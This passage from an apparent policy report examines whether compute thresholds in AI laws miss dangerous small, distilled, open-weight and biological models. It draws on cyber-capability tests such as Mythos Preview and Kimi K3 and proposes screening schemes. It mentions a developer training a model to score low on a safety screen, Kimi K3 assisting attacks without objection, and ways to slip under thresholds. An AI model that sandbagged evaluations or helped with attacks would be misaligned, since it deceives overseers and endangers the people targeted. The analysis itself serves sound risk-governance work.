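The largest biological models may eventually reach the thresholds. Their training compute grew eight- to tenfold a year for about six years, according to Epoch AI's earlier dataset, but growth among the largest models has since slowed. Evo 2 used less than four times as much compute as xTrimoPGLM-100B, which finished training 20 months before Evo 2's announcement. At that pace, the largest model would pass the EU threshold in early 2027 and the state threshold around the end of 2029. This projection is unreliable because it is based on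 only two models, and the state laws may not cover specialised models of any size.

### How many tools cause concern

The most systematic attempt to rate the danger of these tools is *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), from RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The team found 1,131 tools through literature searches and expert suggestions, and judged that 367 might have leading capabilities. From these they chose 57 to cover a range of tasks, designs and abilities relevant to misuse, then scored each tool on those abilities and on its maturity and availability.

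The team rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should be reviewed case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several Red tools predict mutations that might help a pathogen evade immunity, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source.

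That percentage should be treated with caution because the group has only 13 tools, so a single tool moves it by almost eight points. Availability also counts towards a tool's score, which made open tools more likely to be placed in the Red group. A more informative result, reported by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, is that the index showed no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant abilities and how accessible it was, so developers apparently did not restrict access to the more dangerous tools.

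The ratings are expert judgements made to decide which tools deserve deeper testing, which Zakaria recommends doing urgently. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't disclose which tools it assessed, so outsiders can't easily check the ratings. Withholding the names is sensible, since a public list of the most dangerous open tools would help people who want to misuse them. But legislators get only a count of worrying tools and can't tell whether those tools share any feature that a law could use.

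Epoch AI found that only 3.2% of the models in its database have any documented safeguards, such as filtered training data or limits on access. Frontier language models, 95% of which have safeguards, raise that figure. Among the other biological models, the share is 1.4%, or about 17 models. About 12 biology-specific models have a documented risk assessment, and developers report testing about nine for dangerous capabilities.

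Epoch AI used language models to extract most of this data from published papers, then checked by hand every entry that reported safeguards. A developer that took precautions without writing about them would count as having none. Many of the models probably need no safeguards, since the database includes many tools for designing drug molecules and ordinary proteins. Epoch AI also did not assess whether the safeguards it found work. The low percentage is best read as evidence that developers in this field do not routinely check for danger.

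### University groups as developers

Universities produce the vast majority of the models in the database, followed by research institutes and companies. Companies are much more prominent among the 72 models Epoch AI marks as notable, though Epoch AI knows little about what drug companies build in-house. Most developers don't restrict access. About 58% publish the code needed to run their model and 23% publish its weights.

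About one in five of the models is a fine-tuned version of an existing one, most commonly ESM-2, an open family of protein models from Meta. Fine-tuning these models takes very little compute. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* describes fine-tuning ESM models with up to 3 billion parameters on a single H100 per run. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations in a day, or roughly 1/290,000 of the EU threshold.

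In biology, the models that worry biosecurity experts come largely from the university laboratories and open-source projects that the exemption is meant to spare. Some of these developers assess the risk voluntarily. *Protein Set Transformer*, a model of viral proteins, was judged low-risk by its developers, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. But this was a self-assessment, and no law required them to do it or to share the result.

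According to Zakaria, the tools also come from 76 countries, and the 57 tools in the index come from 24. A testing duty in California or New York would reach few of the tools' developers.

### The American threshold for biological data

The 2023 executive order, since revoked, is the clearest attempt to give biological models a threshold of their own. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model trained with more than 10^23 "using primarily biological sequence data". Developers had to report to the federal government on their cybersecurity, red-teaming and other risk management. The lower figure made sense given how small these models are. The largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 would have been well above it.

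Soon after the order was issued, Epoch AI identified one biological model above the limit, xTrimoPGLM-100B, at about six times the threshold. Its developers were Tsinghua University and BioMap, a company based in China that an American rule could hardly compel to report. Over a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. The open version of ESM3, released later, is also under 10^23. The order would therefore have covered the largest ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale kept on its own servers, but not the open version, which anyone could copy.

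Epoch AI also noted that a developer could avoid the biological threshold by mixing in other data. Galactica-120B, a 2022 language model, was trained with more than 10^23 operations, partly on large protein and gene databases. The biological threshold probably didn't apply because most of the model's training data was text, and its training compute was far below the general threshold of 10^26 operations.

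A larger model could train on much more biological data and still not have to be reported to the government. A run of 10^25 FLOP typically uses about ten trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that public databases hold roughly seven billion distinct protein sequences. At an assumed 300 amino acids each, these would come to about two trillion tokens, a fifth of the run's total. Training on them would use some 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is twenty times the biological threshold and about as much as all of Evo 2's training.

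The word "primarily" caused the gap. A rule could instead count the compute a developer uses to train on biological sequences, regardless of the model's other training data. This would be easy to calculate, because compute rises in proportion to tokens. But the rule would still treat a model of soil bacteria and a model of human viruses as equally risky, although the contents of the data matter more here than the amount.

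### The EU's language criterion

The EU took a different route, and its law may not cover biological models at all. The most detailed analysis is by Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. They go through the AI Act and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models as follows:

1. The duties to evaluate a model and reduce its risks apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, so ESM3 must count as general-purpose before anything else matters.
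2. The Act's definition requires "significant generality", competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, and the ability to fit into many other products. ESM3 clearly fits into other products. The Act doesn't say whether many tasks within one science amount to generality.
3. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, point both ways. One suggests treating a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, which describes ESM3. Another gives only text, audio, images and video as examples.
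4. The Commission's guidelines resolve the doubt against ESM3. Their indicator for a general-purpose model is more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. They reason that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and they list models of the weather or of physical systems as outside the scope.
5. ESM3 takes in and produces proteins, so it fails the language part of the indicator and never reaches the question of systemic risk. The annex that the Commission would use to classify a smaller model as a systemic risk mentions biological sequences, but that power extends only to models that already count as general-purpose.

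Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 "does not appear to be meaningfully regulated by the Act". They think this defeats the law's purpose, because the recitals list lowered barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk. They also argue that ESM3 is general in the relevant sense, since it can design proteins, predict their structures and describe their functions with little retraining.

The exclusion is not final, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Hopkins sees two ways the Commission could still include such models. It could treat protein sequences as a kind of language, since the guidelines don't require the language to be human. It could also rely on a paragraph that includes models that fail the indicator but "exceptionally" show significant generality. That paragraph could bring in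 ESM3, but this is uncertain because the guidelines' examples of excluded models closely resemble it.

Qureshi and colleagues also mistakenly attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest ESM3, but Hayes and colleagues give that figure for the largest. The open version, on which Qureshi and colleagues base their risk analysis, is therefore below 10^23 FLOP and also fails the language test. If the Commission accepted proteins as a language, the indicator would cover the 98-billion-parameter model, which users could reach only through a service with safety filters, but it would still leave out the open one. The correction does not affect the argument about generality, which rests on parameters and tasks rather than compute.

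The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Hopkins says this exemption doesn't apply to the largest ESM3, a commercial product, but could apply to academic work. Even under a broader definition, the Act might therefore regulate few of the university models that make up most of the field.

### The case against a lower threshold

Qureshi and colleagues base their claim that ESM3 is dangerous on the biorisk chain, a list of seven steps from forming an intention to releasing a pathogen. They judge that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier. If an attacker must complete every step, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each:

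P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

Raising four of the factors by a fifth roughly doubles the result, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.1. The main reason for calm is that, under the same formula, someone with only a one in a thousand chance of getting through the laboratory work can't have an overall chance above one in a thousand, however good the design software is. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that practical obstacles such as laboratory access remain significant.

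Most of the experimental evidence suggests that laboratory work is the hard part. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which novices using language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those without them, but the trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant gain in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues also found no published case of AI designing a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested. Evo models have produced working viruses that infect bacteria, including 16 in one experiment, but a later study found that Evo 2 succeeded only when it stayed close to known sequences.

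This is less reassuring when the attacker is skilled. A state laboratory or an organised group with trained staff has already overcome much of the practical difficulty, and Chan and colleagues note that even a modest improvement could matter more for such attackers. Controls on materials are also imperfect. Companies that make DNA to order screen customers' requests, but Zakaria reports that Microsoft researchers found screening software missed some AI-generated sequences. The researchers' work led to better detection methods.

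Opponents of a lower threshold can also point out that good tools are already public. ESMFold, an older and smaller model, scored 0.865 on a standard test of protein structure prediction, against 0.895 for the 98-billion-parameter ESM3, and nobody can withdraw the open copies of ESM-2 that many laboratories build on. New duties would do little about abilities that people already have, but they could matter for new ones. Zakaria notes that most of the 57 leading tools were less than 18 months old when the team studied them.

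The most serious objection to a lower threshold is the burden on ordinary research. A threshold that included ESM3's open version would have to be below about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or $11,000 of rented compute, which many university groups can afford. It would mostly cover harmless work. In UniProtKB, one of the main protein databases, 97% of entries come from cellular organisms such as animals, plants and bacteria, and 2% come from viruses. Even a rule confined to viral data would burden valuable medical research. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used protein models in the COVID-19 pandemic to predict how the virus would change and to speed up vaccines and treatments.

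Testing every model in Epoch AI's database would cost about $29 million at $24,000 each, the earlier estimate for repeated automated tests of a small model. The true cost is unknown, because those tests are for language models and a protein model can't answer a list of questions. About nine biology-specific models have a reported test, which suggests that few developers have designed alternatives.

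Some proposals rely less on the model's developer. A RAND report from August 2026 recommends nine measures, including protecting sensitive biological tools and datasets, controlling the materials needed for a weapon, and detecting outbreaks early, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). RAND is also building a calculator that lets developers of biological tools rate their own model's risk and find suitable safeguards. A university group could use it at almost no cost, but it is voluntary, and RAND says it will not serve as a safety certificate.

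## Efficiently trained, distilled and compressed models below the threshold

Biological models can be dangerous even when trained with little compute, because their abilities depend heavily on data. General-purpose models depend more on compute, and the filter argument assumes that new dangerous abilities appear first in the largest of them. Even if that is right, smaller models acquire the same abilities later. Developers find ways to train with less compute, transfer the abilities of large models to small ones, compress finished models to run on ordinary hardware, and get better results from a model by running it longer on each task. The safety of the exemption depends largely on how long dangerous abilities take to spread from models above the threshold to models below it.

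### How fast the compute for a given ability falls

Improvements in algorithmic efficiency let developers reach a given capability with less training compute. One example is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model to process each token. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. By the earlier rule of thumb, training a model like this on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. If the model used all 671 billion parameters for every token, training would take 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold. The resulting model would probably be somewhat better, but not in proportion to the extra compute.

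Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year. The time it takes to fall tenfold is then:

years = ln 10 / ln g

If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of g each year, a tenfold fall takes about 2.1 years when g is 3 and 1.3 years when g is 6. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this compute had halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Their range for the halving time was five to 14 months, which puts g between about 1.8 and 5.3 and the time for a tenfold fall between 1.4 and 3.9 years. The estimate is based on how well models predicted ordinary text up to 2023. Nobody has measured g for dangerous abilities, and it may be higher or lower than for general language skill.

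Replacing the 10 in the same formula with the ratio of a model's compute to the threshold gives the time until developers can match the model's capabilities without exceeding the threshold.

| Compute when the capability first appears | Below 10^26 if g = 3 | Below 10^26 if g = 6 | Below 10^25 if g = 3 | Below 10^25 if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 8 months | 5 months | 2.7 years | 1.7 years |
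| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.5 years | 11 months | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

At g = 3, the EU's lower threshold adds about two years before someone could build an exempt model with the capability. All these dates are the earliest possible, and they assume that the new methods work as well on small training runs as on large ones. Somebody also has to want to build the model and know how.

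Money is the smaller obstacle. Suppose the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of g each year, and chips keep getting cheaper at the rate Heim and Koessler cite. Matching a model that costs $174 million to train today would then cost about $10 million two years from now if g is 3, or about $2.5 million if g is 6.

*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, made an early version of this objection, apparently in spring 2024. It argued that a rule based on company size works against companies' usual wish to grow, while a compute threshold gives developers another reason to cut a cost they already want to reduce. Its example was a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with roughly 1/18 of the parameters. It concluded that a threshold that rises with the frontier does little for safety, because smaller developers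 soon reach the same level.

More efficient methods make models below the threshold more capable, but large developers use the same methods. A company that trains with 10^27 FLOP also gets more from a better algorithm, so it can stay ahead. That lead is useful to a defender who needs the better model, but it doesn't protect against an ability that is dangerous at a fixed level, such as breaking into a hospital's network, once models can reach that level with little compute.

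### Distillation

Distillation is a faster route. The large model, called the teacher, often writes out its reasoning, so the smaller one, called the student, learns from worked answers that are better than its own training would have produced.

Distillation takes so little compute that a compute threshold hardly registers it. Training a 70-billion-parameter student on a billion tokens of a teacher's answers takes about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which costs roughly $730 in rented compute. That is close to Appenzeller and Perault's estimate of under $1,000 for the DeepSeek model based on Llama. If the original 70-billion-parameter model had been trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would have taken 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total including distillation would still be under the EU threshold. On a plain reading of the state laws, the compute used to train someone else's teacher model doesn't count.

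Student models are usually weaker than their teachers and learn mostly what the teachers' answers contain. A teacher that refuses to discuss pathogens passes on little about them directly, but it can still pass on general programming skill, which is hard to separate from skill at breaking software.

It isn't clear how much the leading open-weight models owe to distillation. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of large-scale distillation of American models to build Kimi K3. Anthropic has made similar accusations against several Chinese laboratories, with which it competes. Moonshot had not responded to Kratsios, and none of the allegations has been proved.

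### Compression and computation at the time of use

Compression makes a trained model smaller. The most common method, quantisation, stores each parameter with fewer digits, which makes the model's answers slightly worse. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter and 15 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.

Compressing a model does not lower the compute used to train it, so it can't bring a covered model under the threshold. Compression can let more people run a model, but it doesn't help much with the largest open ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.56 terabytes even when compressed, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a recommended set-up of 64 or more AI chips. A criminal could rent that many chips but couldn't run the model unnoticed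 at home.

More computation at the time of use can also make up for less training. A developer can let the model reason for longer, give it tools, or run it many times and keep the best result. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. AISI also found that a bigger token budget took the best models from two-hour tasks to 14-hour ones. The training total includes none of this extra computation. But each try costs money, and repeating a task doesn't help a model that never succeeds at it, so a person with a weak model can't buy unlimited ability.

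### Small models and ordinary crime

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, measured how quickly small models gain the abilities of larger ones. He averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge, using more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each date, he found the 25th-percentile size of the models that had passed a given average score. By this measure, the size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

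This is a fall in model size, which doesn't give a value for g, because a model with a tenth of the parameters trained on ten times as much text uses the same compute. Developers also tune models to do well on public leaderboards, as Puri acknowledges, so part of the gain may not carry over to real tasks. The data seem to come from spring 2025, and the best model on the list, which scored 52%, is well behind today's open models.

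Puri then estimated what it would take to run four kinds of campaign with models of under 30 billion parameters: fraudulent emails to a company's staff, a network of fake social media accounts, phone scams with a cloned voice, and fake intimate images for extortion. He based the size of three campaigns on real cases. He modeled the email campaign on a 2015 fraud that cost the network equipment company Ubiquiti over $46 million, assuming about ten messages to each of 1,000 employees. He modeled the social media campaign on about 65,000 posts by 13,000 automated accounts around the Brexit referendum.

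He measured the computation needed for one email, image or second of speech on a V100, an older Nvidia chip, and scaled it up to a full campaign. He repeated the calculation many times with different message lengths, model sizes and time limits, then widened the resulting range by a factor of ten in each direction. One V100 or one high-end Apple desktop chip could handle most of the range for each campaign. Ten V100s could handle all of it, and he estimates their second-hand price at a few thousand dollars.

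A rough check gives a similar answer for the fake accounts. At Puri's upper figures, generating 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each with a 30-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10^17 FLOP. An H100 would need 25 minutes at the utilisation assumed for training. At a hundredth of that utilisation, it would need about 42 hours, which would cost roughly $100.

The simulation covers only the computing. Nobody sent the emails or measured how many people fell for them, and Puri says it is not fully proven that models this small are good enough. The evidence he cites is fairly strong for persuasion, where models as small as 7 billion parameters changed political opinions about as well as many larger ones, but weaker for live phone calls.

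These results show that small models can help with fraud, but they weaken the case for the compute exemption less than they seem to. The state laws are about catastrophic risks, and a fraud that takes $46 million from one company is far below that scale. A lower threshold wouldn't stop such fraud. By Puri's estimate, the compute for a single protein study could generate hundreds of millions of fake images, posts or words of speech, so a limit low enough to catch the fraud would catch ordinary research first. Fraud laws, banks and email filters can deal with it better than a testing duty on the model's developer.

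### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Cyberattacks are closer to the harms the laws are meant to prevent. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model only to a small group of organisations so that they could repair their software first. The restriction makes sense only if cheaper models can't do the same work, and within days two security companies tested whether they could.

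The first was AISLE, which sells an AI system that finds and repairs software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, describes taking flaws that Anthropic had publicised, isolating the relevant code, and giving it to small, cheap or open-weight models with some explanation of its purpose. All eight models recognised the simpler flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Reaching even the EU's threshold would have taken about 460 trillion training tokens, some 30 times the 15 trillion in the earlier examples, so the model is almost certainly exempt everywhere.

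Results on a subtler flaw were much more uneven. One of eight models explained it fully, another explained it partly, and a third, which had done well on the simpler flaw, concluded that the code was safe. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six of the models the code with the simpler flaw fixed, three times each. They wrongly reported a problem in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time.

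False alarms matter a great deal in a search. If one function in 1,000 has a serious flaw, a model that catches every real flaw but also flags two thirds of the safe functions would raise about 666 false alarms for each real flaw. Most safe code looks less like a known flaw than the repaired function did, so the true false alarm rate would be lower, but somebody would still have to sort through the results. Fort, whose company sells the kind of system that surrounds the model, replies that this system should do the sorting and that it matters more than the model.

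Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran a test closer to the original search. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) covers three leading closed models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two that Semgrep classes as open-source, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. Each model had eight tries at finding each flaw when given the whole file that contained it, and eight more when given only the relevant function.

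| | AISLE: function, with context and some hints | Semgrep: whole file | Semgrep: function only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler flaw | All 8 models recognised it | No model found it reliably; the best made it the main finding in 2 of 8 tries | All 3 leading models recognised it in 8 of 8 tries; the best open one matched the top two in 6 |
| Subtler flaw | 1 of 8 models explained it in full | No complete answer in 40 tries | Many partial answers; no model explained it in full more than twice in 8 tries |

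In Semgrep's tests, the leading models recognised the simpler flaw every time once they had the right function, even without a description of the flaw. The hard part was finding that function. Semgrep's summary is less favourable to the models, saying that none of them found the flaws without extremely revealing hints.

The two tests measure different things, and their results conflict less than the headlines suggested. AISLE's test shows that recognising a flaw in the right piece of code no longer takes a frontier model, at least for simple flaws. Its results are an upper limit on what the same models would find unaided, as Fort says, and none of the models had to produce a working attack. Semgrep's test shows that unguided search was still hard in April 2026, even for the best models on general sale. Semgrep gave the models the right file, so searching a whole program would have been harder.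 It also tested nothing as small as AISLE's cheapest models.

Both samples are tiny, and the results are sensitive to the details of the test. A version of DeepSeek's R1 recognised the simpler flaw in all of AISLE's repeated runs but returned nothing in three of Semgrep's eight. A third company, Vidoc, tested two leading models with a coding agent. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, one model reproduced the subtler flaw in all three tries and the other in none.

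Both companies also had something to gain. AISLE benefits if customers believe the system matters more than access to Anthropic's best model. Semgrep benefits if they believe a model needs help deciding where to look, and its article recommends combining models with the kind of filtering it sells.

The most worrying possibility for the exemption is that a skilled group could write software that picks out suspicious code, then use an exempt model to examine each piece. The expertise would be in the software, which compute thresholds don't cover and tests of the model alone would not reveal. Such a group would already be fairly capable without AI, so the model would mainly save it time rather than create a new kind of attacker.

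### How far open-weight models trail

The best evidence on timing comes from comparing open-weight and closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI concludes that open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

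Other measures give similar figures.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, Epoch AI | Index of cyber ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Index of general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General ability, major releases since 2024 | Roughly 2 to 6 months at release |

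Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and Epoch AI's general index both suggest that open models catch up more slowly on cyber tasks than on others. The Mozilla figure comes from Tom's Hardware's account of a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, because no better open model had appeared. The lag grows by a day every day until the next such release, so figures taken at release understate the usual lag. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The warning time would be longer if measured from the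 first internal test of a new ability.

The lag also does not show the large differences on the hardest tasks. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models scored 76.2% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. The American models reached the most serious level on 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

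It did complete the whole network attack in one try out of ten. If that were its true success rate, about 22 independent tries would give a 90% chance of at least one success. One success in ten is very weak evidence about the rate, and the simulation has no active defenders, whereas a real company might notice the first few attempts. But AISI estimates that one long attempt costs only $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

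By November the gap looked smaller in at least one test. The testing company Vals had models attack two simulated corporate networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which cites WIRED. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model met 73%. On the harder network, they scored 27 and 21 out of 31, respectively. The same month, Lee (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on a widely used browser in a test, at roughly $1,000 each.

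None of these comparisons measures the lag of models below a compute threshold. AISI gives no training compute for the open models it tested, and some may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If the leading open models are exempt, the lag for exempt models is about four to seven months on cyber tasks. If they are covered, exempt models are further behind, and figures from Tom's Hardware suggest by how much. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader, the best one that fits on a single server was 10 points behind, and the best one that fits on a single chip was 23 points behind. If three points corresponded to four months, the single-server and single-chip models would be about one year and two and a half years behind, respectively. Index points probably don't convert into time so neatly, but the longer estimate is close to the 2.1 years that a tenfold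 fall in compute takes at g = 3.

### Whether testing the frontier gives enough warning

Supporters of the exemption can accept nearly all of this. They can reply that small models catch up only after a delay, so testing the largest models shows what small ones will be able to do in a few months or years. Legislators can learn that a danger is coming by testing a handful of strong models instead of thousands of weak ones, and use the delay to prepare.

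Some evidence suggests that defenders use the interval. Mediafax reproduces a social media post about a paper on 13 large firms that got early access to Claude Mythos Preview. These firms disclosed about 120% more software flaws than a comparison group of Chinese technology firms, or about 36 more per firm each month. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain was only about 40%. The evidence is second-hand, Anthropic chose the firms, and disclosed flaws are an imperfect measure of security. But even a 40% gain would be a real benefit of delaying a strong model's public release.

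The argument holds only if defenders get enough warning to prepare, and they may not. Software firms can repair a flaw in weeks, but their customers then have to install the repair. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders too, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions of others. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Papadatos, a critic of open releases, calls Delangue's argument overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Each is probably right about some organisations, since Hugging Face has engineers who can set up an AI defence during an attack and most hospitals don't.

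The lag of four to seven months also describes only past models. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in cyber ability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The lag could lengthen if those jumps took much more compute, or shorten if distillation works well on them. Testing frontier models can't show which will happen or which small model will have the ability first. It also gives no warning of abilities that appear first in other models, as may happen with biological models.

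A few months' warning could also help much less against pathogens than against cyberattacks. Software can be repaired before an attack, but Puri notes that designing and using a biological weapon with AI's help may be much easier than producing and distributing a vaccine.

If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can block users, add filters or withdraw it. AISI points out that these options are permanently lost once a model's weights are public, because people can remove the safeguards and share copies that nobody can monitor. AISI saw few refusals in its own tests, and The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objection. The institutes published that result on July 23, about a week before Moonshot planned to release the weights. The weights came out anyway, so testing before release is not enough if nobody has the power to act on the result.

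Testing an open-weight model after its release can still help defenders understand what they face. But only testing before release can keep a dangerous model from spreading, and no one is required to do this for models below the threshold.

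## Rules that exempt small developers but still catch dangerous small models

A legislature that wants someone to test models below the threshold before release has to decide which ones are worth the expense. Testing a class of models pays when:

p × r × H > c

Testing a model is worth the cost only if p is greater than c / (r × H), where p is the chance that a model in the class is dangerous, H is the harm a dangerous model would do untested, r is the share of that harm that testing averts, and c is the cost of testing one model.

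Suppose a full test costs $500,000 and prevents half the harm a dangerous model would do. That budget might cover specialists and repeated automated tests, but not a human uplift trial. If a dangerous model would do $1 billion of harm, SB 53's property-damage threshold for catastrophic risk, testing is worth the cost when more than one model in 1,000 is dangerous. If it would only help with a $46 million fraud like the one at Ubiquiti, more than one in 46 would have to be dangerous.

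The share r depends on how people respond to the test. A test averts harm only if someone acts on the result, by holding the model back, adding safeguards or warning people who can defend themselves. Testing helps little when an open-weight model is already public, or when criminals can get the same dangerous ability from several other models. It helps most with the first model to have a new ability, which is a good reason to start by testing the largest models.

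Nobody knows p or H for small models. RAND Europe's ratings of biological tools don't supply p, because the team rated only leading tools and a high rating does not show that anyone could do harm with the tool. H is an average that depends heavily on a few extreme cases. The formula can't determine where to draw a line, but it can show which designs still work when the guesses for p and H are wrong.

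### A cheap screen before the full test

Testing all N models costs N × c. The alternative is to give every model a cheap screen at a cost of s each, and then fully test only the share f that the screen flags:

cost = N × s + f × N × c

In a hypothetical case with 1,000 models, a full test costs $500,000 per model, a screen costs $5,000, and the screen flags 2% of models for full testing. Fully testing every model would cost $500 million. Screening every model and fully testing the 20 flagged ones would cost $15 million ($5 million for screening and $10 million for full tests).

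A screen can also miss dangerous models. Suppose ten of the 1,000 models are dangerous and the screen misses one. Screening then finds nine dangerous models for $15 million. Testing everything would find the tenth for another $485 million, which is worth it only if that model would do more than $970 million of harm, since testing averts half the harm. If only one of the 1,000 models is dangerous, the screen has a one in ten chance of missing it, so the harm would have to exceed $9.7 billion to justify testing everything.

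The table uses the same arithmetic to find the best rule at each level of risk. It keeps the invented prices, assumes each dangerous model causes $1 billion of harm, and compares a screen that misses 10% of dangerous models with one that misses 50%.

| Best rule | Screen misses 1 in 10 | Screen misses 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No testing | Fewer than 1 model in 30,000 is dangerous | Fewer than 1 in 17,000 |
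| Screen all, fully test the flagged 2% | Between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 100 | Between 1 in 17,000 and 1 in 500 |
| Fully test all | More than 1 in 100 | More than 1 in 500 |

The middle row spans a factor of about 300 with the better screen, so a legislature could misjudge the risk badly and still pick the right rule. The worse screen narrows that to a factor of about 30. A regulator can also make a screen more cautious by flagging models at a lower score. If that raised the flagged share from 2% to 10%, the total cost would be $55 million, about a ninth of the cost of testing every model.

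The table assumes that the screen misses dangerous models at random, but in practice it won't. Virology questions, for example, miss every model that is dangerous only because it can break into computers. A developer can also deliberately train its model to do badly on the screen. Several short tests for different dangers make a better screen than one long test for a single danger, even if they cost the same.

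The screen works as an exemption for small developers only if someone else pays for most of the full tests in the second stage. Most developers could pay $5,000 for the screen, but a university group with a flagged model could not pay $500,000 for the full test, and it would probably shelve the model whether or not it was dangerous. In the example where nine of 20 flagged models are dangerous, society would lose 11 useful models if their developers did the same.

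### A short test for every model

The simplest design legally requires every developer to run the screen at its own expense. Because the screen measures what the finished model can do, it would catch many of the models that a compute threshold misses, such as distilled models and models trained with unusually efficient methods.

Screening every model would be expensive because there are so many. Hugging Face hosts more than two million, most of them small variations on other people's work, and screening two million at $5,000 each would cost $10 billion. The duty therefore needs a floor, and training compute is the natural measure because a developer can calculate it in advance. A floor of 10^23 FLOP would exempt nearly all hobbyists, and screening would add about 3% to the $170,000 cost of the smallest training run it covered. This floor is still a compute threshold, but it is a thousand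 times lower than the states' threshold and carries a much lighter duty.

The quality of the answers is harder to fix. A low score is good evidence of safety only if testers tried hard to get good answers from the model, and a developer that wants to release its model has no reason to do so. Short tests also underestimate agents, whose performance can keep improving with more tokens. A regulator could publish a standard set of tools and a minimum token budget, which would make testing more expensive but the results comparable.

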